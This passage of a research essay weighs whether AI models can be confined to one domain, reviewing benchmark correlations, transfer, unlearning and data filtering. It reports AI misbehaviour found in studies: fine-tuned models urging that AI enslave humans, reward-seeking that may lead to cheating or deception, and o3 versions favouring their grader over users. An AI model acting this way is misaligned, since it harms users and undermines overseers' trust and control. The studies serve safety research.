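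However, the paper calculates a separate correlation within each model. The p-values imply that each one rests on about seven pairs of scores, probably one for each area of law on the exam, so only a correlation above about 0.75 would have been significant. More importantly, a correlation within a single model such as GPT-4 can't show whether models that are better at law are also better at reasoning. The paper's average scores do allow that comparison, and across the six models, law and reasoning correlate at about 0.83. Six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but it suggests that the two abilities are coupled.

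### The common-cause objection

All these studies compare models that companies chose to build, and companies try to improve nearly everything at once. They usually train a new model with better methods and with more data and computing power for every subject. Scores in medicine and programming would therefore rise together from one model to the next even if the two skills were unrelated inside the model.

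Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for all of them. The difference matters for confinement because a developer could make a medical specialist in the contingent world by not paying for the rest, but that wouldn't work in the deep world.

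Burnham counts Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. Companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since some of that money would be wasted if every skill improved together. But companies might spend it even if training in one industry also helped in others.

Model size is one measurable common cause of abilities rising together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In an ordinary factor analysis, the dominant factor appeared to be mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns then built an alternative statistical model in which size influences several distinct abilities, which in turn determine the scores. It fitted the data better after accounting for complexity,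 and the dominant factor disappeared.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and linked about 40% of the variation in scores to size. They compared six possible structures for the abilities behind the scores and adopted one that combines a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted answers that the researchers had held back better than a general factor alone (0.95 against 0.90, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So even in this data, a model's scores depend on something specific to each test as well as on its general level.

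A made-up example shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose that scores in medicine and programming each correlate with model size at 0.8, and with each other at 0.75. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among models of the same size, the correlation would be

(0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.31

Most of the apparent coupling would then be due to size.

Correcting for size doesn't settle the question, though, because size has this effect only when the training data is broad. A larger chess network gets better at chess but doesn't learn law. Researchers would need samples that include very large models trained mainly on medicine to find out what such models could do outside it, and hardly any exist. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain. AlphaFold couldn't get a score at all because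 it can't take the tests.

Another explanation lies between Burnham's two worlds. Krakauer traces it to Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Suppose medicine and programming each depend on 100 small, equally weighted skills, 75 of which they share, and all the skills vary independently. Scores in the two fields would correlate at 0.75 without any single general ability.

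This is a statistical version of the argument from prerequisites. A developer could leave out the 25 skills that only programming needs without making the model worse at medicine, but the capability limit would be weak, because anyone who wanted the model to program would only have to add those 25 skills.

The correlations suggest that a hospital that buys a better general model for diagnosis will usually get one that is better at programming too. But they can't show whether a developer could improve a model's diagnoses without also improving its programming. Training experiments test that more directly.

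### Cyber skills in general models

Hacking is a useful test case because it could do serious harm and a medical customer has no need for it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million in which companies used the model to secure important software.

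Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence up to June. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, only one of them explicitly about defence, into an index like Epoch's general index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

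Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, are consistent with this pattern. In these tests, a model must work its way through a simulated computer network without help. Mythos Preview completed one of the networks in three of ten attempts. No other model in Epoch AI's comparison had completed it.

Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding them rose sharply at the same time, so this is another correlation with a likely common cause. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw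 and raised four false alarms.

These results make Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but they strengthen the case for coupling. If small models can already recognise serious flaws, the ability is common among general models and doesn't depend on one company's special effort.

We can't tell from the scores whether anyone planned the ability, because they would look the same if a company had trained the model directly on security exercises. Comparing the model's gains on the cyber and general indexes would help. Similar gains would suggest that the cyber skills came with general progress, while a much larger cyber gain would suggest more targeted work.

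Claude's strong cyber skills could also be a by-product of Anthropic's work on coding in particular, since repairing software and attacking it take similar skills. If so, it would be very hard to build a coding assistant that can't hack, but the developer of a medical model could limit its hacking ability by leaving most of the code out of the training data.

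## Training experiments: what teaching one domain does to the others

Training experiments largely avoid the common-cause problem in test scores because researchers decide what each model learns. They can show whether a skill is hard to learn without wider training, and what an already broad model gains or loses from narrow training.

### A skill that networks learned only alongside simpler ones

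The cleanest evidence that a narrow skill can require wider training comes from *On the creation of narrow AI*, in which Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained small neural networks on artificial parity problems. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the network must output 0 if the number of 1s in certain positions is even and 1 if it is odd. The network has to learn from examples which positions count.

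Suppose a network receives the six-bit string 101101 and has two subtasks. Each is to find the parity of certain positions: 0 if they hold an even number of 1s, and 1 if they hold an odd number. Subtask A uses positions 1 and 4, which hold two 1s, so the answer is 0. Subtask B uses positions 2 and 6, which hold one 1, so the answer is 1. Extra "control bits" at the front of the string switch each subtask on or off. When both are on, the network has to give the parity of all four positions, which hold three 1s, so the answer is 1. A network that can already do A and B has a shortcut, because the parity of their two answers is also the parity of all four positions.

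The experiment used 64 bits and four subtasks of four positions each, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the composite, and 27 of them learned the composite within two billion examples, most in fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

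The networks in the mixture probably worked out the four small parities in their first layer and combined them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse, as this explanation predicts. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite, and those 19 took much longer.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real domains. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on broad text data. Parity is also an extreme case, because a network that knows 15 of the 16 positions still can't do better than guessing. With most real skills, partial knowledge helps. A student who knows half the causes of chest pain will diagnose more patients correctly than one who knows none, and can improve from there.

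The wider training in this experiment also consisted entirely of parts of the final task, so the result doesn't show that a skill needs training from outside its own domain. Researchers have to study that question in models trained on real subjects.

### Code and ordinary language

The best-known claim of transfer between real domains is that learning to program makes language models better at reasoning in general. It began as a correlation, because early models trained on a lot of code also turned out to be good at step-by-step reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested it in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) by pretraining models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%, and it raised performance on code itself twelvefold. The percentages are relative,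 so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50% on a reasoning test to about 54%.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found that a larger share of code in the pretraining data improved performance on mathematics and tasks with structured output, but reduced it on some tests of grammar and real-world knowledge.

These results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants a medical model that can't program. At this scale, leaving code out of the training data would slightly weaken the model's reasoning and remove nearly all of its programming ability. The models were tiny by current standards, though, and models that do harder reasoning could lose more of it.

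Transfer from text to code has a longer record. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) recount in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* that Meta made its Code Llama models by training a general model, Llama 2, further on code, and that these models beat specialists trained from scratch. The 7-billion-parameter version matched a general Llama 2 model ten times its size on programming. Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that text pretraining saves computing power when code is scarce but can hinder training when code is plentiful. A general starting point is therefore most useful in domains with little data.

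### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Since 2025 most transfer experiments have trained a finished base model on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. They use two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually from a stronger model.

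Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions as ways to teach mathematics to Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model from Alibaba. Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved its programming and raised its average on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, from 45.7% to 53.2%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that average from 45.7% to 21.1%.

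A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. They also included Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter general model from Google. Transfer looked much less dependable than in the earlier study.

| Score (%) | Qwen3 before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Gemma 3 before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
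|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Healthcare exam (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
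| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics made Qwen3 better at programming and planning but worse at using tools. It made Gemma 3 worse at planning and better at using tools. Gemma 3 also learned much less mathematics, so it had less to transfer to other domains. Neither model's score changed by as much as a point on the healthcare exam, the closest of these tests to medicine.

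Huan and colleagues' more optimistic conclusion depends partly on their transferability index, which divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored about 80 on other reasoning tasks, but most of that came from the planning test, where they recorded a rise from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3% on that test, so the very low starting score probably reflects how the questions were asked or marked. Without the planning test, the index falls to about 15.

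Smaller experiments also suggest that skills transfer little between domains. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed scores in programming and science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes a model that kept a balanced mix of skills after the same kind of training but gained little outside mathematics.

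Transfer can also be lopsided. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and tested it in all four. Its mathematics improved whichever domain it trained on, though puzzles helped least. Its science improved somewhat with training in other domains, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with their own data.

One likely reason is that the base model was already trained on a great deal of mathematics but had few puzzle-solving skills. Almost any training that rewards careful work would then bring out its mathematical knowledge, while there was little puzzle-solving ability to bring out. If so, much of the apparent transfer into mathematics is closer to eliciting existing knowledge than to new learning.

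### What reinforcement learning changes inside a domain

Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account of this. They treat solving a problem as two steps, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model chooses each strategy, and some of that change carries over to new problems that resemble the training problems. Let S be the strategies that the most similar training problems favour, and M the strategies that work on the new problem. In the idealised case where training runs to completion, the model's chance of choosing a strategy that works is

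P(S ∩ M) / P(S)

where P is the base model's original probability of choosing a strategy in each set.

Suppose a base model tries algebra on 30% of its attempts at a scheduling problem, case-by-case search on 20%, a rough sketch on 10%, and other methods on the rest. Only algebra and the sketch work, so the model has a 40% chance of choosing a workable strategy. If training on mathematics makes it use only algebra and search, in the same ratio as before, that chance rises to 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If only the sketch had worked, the chance would have fallen from 10% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one new task and hurt on another, depending on which strategies each task needs and which ones the base model already tended to use.

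The experiments partly fit this account. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions from Qwen3 before training with 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared among the base model's 16. Some of those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than absent.

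Repeated attempts show how much a base model can already do. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a yearly American mathematics contest, the base model got about 16% of single attempts right and the trained model 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 27 of them at least once and the trained model 25. A few of these successes may be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, but training seems to have made existing ability more reliable. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model's attempts hardly ever succeeded, training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

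Reinforcement learning in one domain is therefore a poor way to confine a model to that domain. It changes which abilities the model readily uses, but most of the others remain, and someone who tries harder can still draw them out.

Mathematics and programming seem more closely linked than most pairs of domains. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems and trained for the same number of steps, Qwen3 scored 30.2% on a set of competitive programming problems, up from 23.6% with mathematics alone. Its AIME 2024 score also rose, from 33.1% to 46.2%. These results come from only one training run per mixture, but scores on two other mathematics tests also rose, by 6 and 7 points.

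### What supervised fine-tuning takes away

Supervised fine-tuning seems to narrow models much more. After training on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, Qwen3 lost a third of its programming score and two-thirds of its score for following instructions. Both models scored exactly zero on a set of science questions and on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a given answer contains made-up information. If these abilities were really gone, a developer could confine a model to one domain by fine-tuning it enough.

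A model that had forgotten everything could still get about half of HaluEval's yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a score of zero means that the tested model didn't answer in a form the marking software recognised. On the science questions, Cheng and colleagues also cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and a model that has learned to imitate long reasoning can easily reach that limit before answering.

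Two other tests required no writing and were scored by which of the given answers the model considered most probable. Qwen3's score on the healthcare exam barely changed, from 36.1% to 36.4%, and its score on MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. Gemma 3 lost 5 points on the exam and 9 on MC-TACO, much less than it lost on the written tests. Much of what looks like lost ability is probably a change in how the models respond, which is more like an unintended limit on behaviour than a limit on capability.

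The amount of forgetting also depends on the text that the model imitates. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compares three kinds of training data for the same mathematics task. Models that imitated bare answers forgot the most. Those that imitated another model's reasoning forgot less. Models that imitated reasoning from a version of themselves already trained with reinforcement learning forgot little and still learned the new task well. Models seem to forget more when the training text is further from what they would have written themselves. This may be why Gemma 3 forgot more than Qwen3, since the worked solutions came from a larger Qwen3 model.

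So a developer can fine-tune a specialist without making it forget much, which is useful to companies that sell general assistants. It also suggests that specialising a model won't confine it to one domain as a side effect.

### Medical models and their base models

The evidence is mixed on whether training a general model further on medical text makes it better at medical tasks. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared seven publicly available medical language models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because earlier comparisons had often used prompts that favoured the medical version. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 12.1% of comparisons, did worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

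Most of these models had trained further on public medical papers and textbooks, which were probably already in the general models' training data. Better data and training can produce larger gains. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scored 87.7% on questions from medical licensing exams, compared with 74.9% for the general model it was built from, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) by Sellergren and colleagues. It scored slightly lower than the general model on general tests, but remained a broad model.

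Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested specialisation under more controlled conditions. They took general Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on Portuguese web pages. They trained some versions on one pass through 58 billion tokens of unfiltered text and others on seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting text, which took the same computing power. They then tested the models on Brazilian professional exams, including the one that doctors with foreign degrees have to pass.

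The team measured perplexity, which for a single question is 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Lower is better. A model that is 50% sure of the right answer has a perplexity of 2, and one that is 80% sure has a perplexity of 1.25. The specialised models beat the general ones at every size, and larger specialised models needed less training to reach their best performance. The specialised 14-billion-parameter model used 4.3 times less computing power than its general counterpart and still did better. The team had expected the benefit of specialising to shrink in larger models, because they have room for both kinds of knowledge.

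That is good evidence that focused data is an efficient way to improve a model in one field. It is weaker evidence about the best systems, because the general versions had also trained on ordinary Portuguese web pages, which are a weak substitute for what a leading company uses. The medical data was also only loosely medical, because the web collection contained so little medical text that the team had to accept pages that scored 1.4 out of 5, whereas legal pages had to score above 3.

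Specialisation didn't make these models much narrower either. Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested them for forgetting with nearly 4,700 general questions in English. As the models got larger, the specialised ones forgot less than the general ones. The specialised models needed fewer training steps to reach their best performance, so training overwrote less of their earlier knowledge.

In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025), Dedhia, Kansal and Jha of Princeton University make a proposal that sounds much closer to Suleyman's. They argue that general text is a poor way to learn a deep subject, and that a model should instead learn simple facts and then how to combine them. They take the facts from a medical knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two concepts. One chain of links might run from a diet without fruit to vitamin C deficiency, then to scurvy, then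 to bleeding gums. Software turns such chains into questions with worked reasoning, and longer chains make harder questions.

This curriculum resembles the parity experiment, in which networks learned a hard task by learning its parts. The team used 24,000 of these questions to train a model called QwQ-Med-3. It beat leading reasoning models of the time on a test the team had built to cover 15 areas of medicine, and its scores also improved on existing sets of medical questions.

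But the team built QwQ-Med-3 by fine-tuning QwQ-32B rather than training a model from the knowledge graph alone. QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model from Alibaba that was already good at mathematics and programming. The curriculum added medical skill and wasn't designed to remove those abilities. Dedhia and colleagues also have no need to confine any one model, because they want many specialist models to work together and hope that AGI will emerge from the combination.

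These experiments suggest that medical training with good data can make a model better at medicine than a general model of the same size and generation, but doesn't do so reliably. They provide no evidence that this training narrows a model's abilities enough to matter. To show otherwise, a developer would have to report the specialist model's programming and hacking skills alongside its medical scores, after seriously trying to elicit both.

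### Conduct spreads further than skill

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves, and these changes have spread much more widely than skills have. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored.

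On eight questions the team selected, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. On a broader set of questions the team fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The change did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was the same, the change seems to come from what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions.

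Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one domain can also make it misaligned in others. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial tips, or reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), including in models that learned the bad behaviour through reinforcement learning. They traced the misalignment largely to an internal feature that also responds to villains in text, and found that training on a few hundred good examples mostly reversed it.

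These rates depend heavily on the model and the questions, and even the worst models gave ordinary answers most of the time. The experiments used training data that was bad almost throughout, which no medical developer would knowingly choose. But they show that when a developer fine-tunes a general model on medicine, faults in the medical data can change how the model responds to questions about unrelated subjects, a risk that a protein model such as AlphaFold doesn't have.

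Good conduct can spread in the same way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, humility about what it knows, and concern for people's wellbeing. The training scenarios came from fields such as healthcare, education, science and law, and made up only a small share of the model's reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered deception, flattery and cheating among other things. Some tests involved health, which was also a training field, so not all of the improvement crossed domains. But Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the gains extended beyond the training fields and held up when people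 tried to manipulate the model.

The difference from mathematics makes sense because a trick for solving equations helps only with some problems, while honesty or carelessness can show up in almost any answer. For a developer who relies on a behaviour limit, this means that some training in good conduct may protect a model in situations nobody tested, but a flaw in one part of the training may weaken it everywhere.

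### Varied training and strategies that work everywhere

Training can also encourage traits that nobody meant to reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposed a way to measure this. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes mathematically which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. A trait is anything an observer can identify in a model's attempts at a task, such as checking its work or reasoning about what the grader will reward.

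A simplified calculation shows the basic idea. Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the trait's new share is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%

After another round it is 20%, and it keeps growing as long as it goes together with success.

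Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a response's hidden quality, but the trait tended to accompany quality. Whether the trait became more or less common was associated with its correlation with reward at the start of training. A medical model could similarly pick up a confident tone because its better diagnoses happened to sound confident.

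Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of task, each paired with a program that scores it). Seeking reward for its own sake is one such strategy, because every environment has a score. This is dangerous because a model that mainly pursues a high score may cheat or deceive people when doing so would raise it.

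The reason is that a general strategy gets practice in every environment, whereas a trick that works in one gets little help from training in the others. Suppose that a developer divides an amount of training T equally among N environments, and that practice in one environment carries over to each of the others at a rate c. The effective practice that a strategy gets in each environment is then

(T/N) × (1 + c(N − 1))

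With a single environment this equals T for every strategy, so general strategies have no advantage. With 100 environments, a general strategy with c = 0.5 gets about half of T, while a local trick with c = 0.05 gets about 6% of T, so the general strategy gets more than eight times as much practice. These numbers are invented, but adding environments favors the general strategy whenever it carries over better than the local trick.

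*Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. This result assumes that thinking about reward helps a model on average and carries over at least as well as direct skill. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.

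The prediction is partly encouraging for developers of specialist systems, because a model whose reinforcement learning covers only a few related tasks should face less pressure to seek reward in general. This would be a reason to prefer narrow training even where it doesn't limit the model's capabilities. It is also a better argument for the control premise than most, because it concerns what the model tends to do and doesn't assume that alignment has already succeeded.

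The advantage shrinks if the specialist starts from a general model that has already been through varied reinforcement learning, because the model may keep tendencies it acquired then. Medical training can also be varied. A system that questions patients, orders tests, chooses treatments and monitors costs would train in many environments with many different scores. The pressure that favours reward-seeking also favours useful general strategies, such as checking arithmetic or looking for evidence against a first guess, so a developer who keeps the training narrow gives up some of those too.

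It is still unclear how much reward-seeking real training produces. In July 2026 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show whether the variety of their training explains the different results.

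## Removal experiments: whether a model's breadth can be taken out or kept out

A general model forgets little about other subjects when it is trained further on medicine, so a developer who wants a system confined to medicine has to deliberately remove the other abilities from a finished model or prevent the model from learning them. Researchers have tried both, and prevention works much better. But nearly all their experiments exclude only one subject, and confining a superintelligence to medicine would mean excluding every other subject, which is much harder.

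In these experiments, the forget set is what researchers want to remove, and the retain set is what they want to keep. Training a model to refuse requests, or filtering what it writes, limits only its behaviour.

### Three ways to cut down a finished model

Pruning deletes parts of a network. *On the creation of narrow AI* describes the usual procedure. The researcher switches off one part, such as a neuron, and measures how much the model's error on the wanted task changes. The score of part g is

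s(g) = | average error with g − average error without g |

After scoring every part, researchers delete those with the lowest scores, then train the smaller network a little more on the wanted task to recover lost performance. Switching off each part in turn would take too long in a large model, so they estimate the scores from the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in each weight.

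Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. If the teacher gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 25% and asthma 5%, the student learns that heart failure is a serious alternative, which the answer "pneumonia" alone wouldn't show. A developer could ask the teacher only medical questions and hope that the student doesn't learn the teacher's other abilities.

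Unlearning keeps the network whole and changes its weights. A typical method trains the model to reduce

λ · L(forget) + (1 − λ) · L(retain)

where L(forget) falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, L(retain) falls as it gets better at the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations when it reads text on the unwanted subject.

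### Why pruning is imprecise

Pruning a skill out of a network is harder when it shares neurons with a skill worth keeping. Michaud and colleagues found that in small networks trained on parity puzzles, even unrelated skills can share neurons. Each network learned two composite puzzles with no parts in common, and the researchers pruned it to keep only one. Even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing that puzzle, a little extra training often restored some of the network's skill at the other. How much the skills overlapped depended on the network's random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

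A sparsity penalty made pruning much more precise. The researchers trained the network for another 10,000 steps on the wanted puzzle, while adding this term to its error:

λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g), summed over all neurons g

The penalty increases the training loss for every active neuron, so training shuts down those the wanted puzzle doesn't need and concentrates the skill in fewer neurons. The researchers could then prune more heavily and could no longer recover the unwanted puzzle.

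They then used images of handwritten digits, where the wanted task was to recognise the even ones. They started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and required each smaller network to get 97% of even digits right. Pruned networks reached this standard with fewer neurons and less data than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Pruning also worked better when they cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, to predict Python code.

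The language model results gave less reason for optimism about narrowness. Once further training had repaired the damage, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. The model doesn't seem to have had separate Python and non-Python neurons, or at least the scores didn't identify them. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test the digit and Python networks on anything else, so we don't know whether pruning made the language model narrower as well as smaller, for example by removing its knowledge of history or French.

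Removal experiments suggest that the prospects for narrow AI depend on what makes a model general. If its generality comes from many circuits for separate tasks, a developer should in principle be able to copy out the relevant ones. If it comes from a single general algorithm, a specialist model as strong as the original in its domain might have to contain that algorithm too.

Many of the strongest openly available models are mixture-of-experts models, which seem better suited to pruning. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports the effects of deleting the experts that a model used heavily in only one domain. Deleting the science experts lowered the model's score on a science test by 11.8 points and changed its mathematics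 and programming scores by just over 2. Deleting the mathematics or programming experts also did most of its damage in the matching domain, so experts specialise to some extent. But the model without its science experts still got 59% on graduate-level science questions, so most of its science ability was elsewhere in the model.

### Unlearned knowledge comes back

Researchers usually check unlearning by briefly retraining the model on a small amount of text about the removed subject. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses text that doesn't contain the answers to the test questions. If the model's answers still improve, it can't have learned them from this text, so unlearning must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

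Most unlearned models fail this kind of check. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with three common methods quickly recovered what they had lost. Its own method slowed the recovery but fell short of retraining the model without the unwanted data. The best result in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) is more encouraging. The researchers made models unlearn 10% of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the removed material. With the best method, the removed answers stayed almost as hard to extract as from a model that had never trained on them. However, removing particular answers is a much smaller task than removing a whole field such as law.

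An ability can also be hidden when nobody set out to remove it. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a general model that its developers specialised heavily in proofs written in Lean, using 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then reinforcement learning. It lost much of its ability to use software tools. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), researchers trained it on just 100 examples of tool use within Lean, and it also became better at calling tools unrelated to mathematics. Testing the model only before this extra training would have made it seem much narrower than it was.

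Fine-tuning a model on a narrow domain for longer may make its other abilities harder to restore. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained small networks to generate sequences from a set of rules, then fine-tuned them to use only some of those rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more retraining a network needed before it used the deleted rules again. For the lowest-level rules, retraining took longer than teaching them to a new network, because it first had to undo the learned suppression of those rules. These networks are tiny, though, and larger models seem to forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting in other areas when it examined general models that Alibaba had trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics, and the bigger models forgot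 less.

### Keeping medicine out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by leaving a subject out of pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology.

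The simplest filter throws out whole documents. This is wasteful, because an article about growing vegetables in water may contain only one clause about *E. coli*. It also misses short medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens:

1. They labelled the medical tokens in a sample of documents, using a tool that picks out interpretable features inside an existing language model.
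2. They trained a small classifier on those labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.
3. The classifier marked the medical tokens in the whole pretraining collection.
4. During pretraining, the new model either saw those tokens without learning to predict them, or saw a placeholder in their place.

The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities. On ordinary health questions, another AI model judged the filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

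Rathi and Radford's headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders. This means that an unfiltered model needs about one 7,000th of the computing power the filtered model used to predict medical text equally well. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th.

If the training run takes a week, the token-filtered model ends up knowing about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would learn in 86 seconds on the same hardware. A document-filtered model ends up knowing about as much as the unfiltered model would learn in 5.6 hours.

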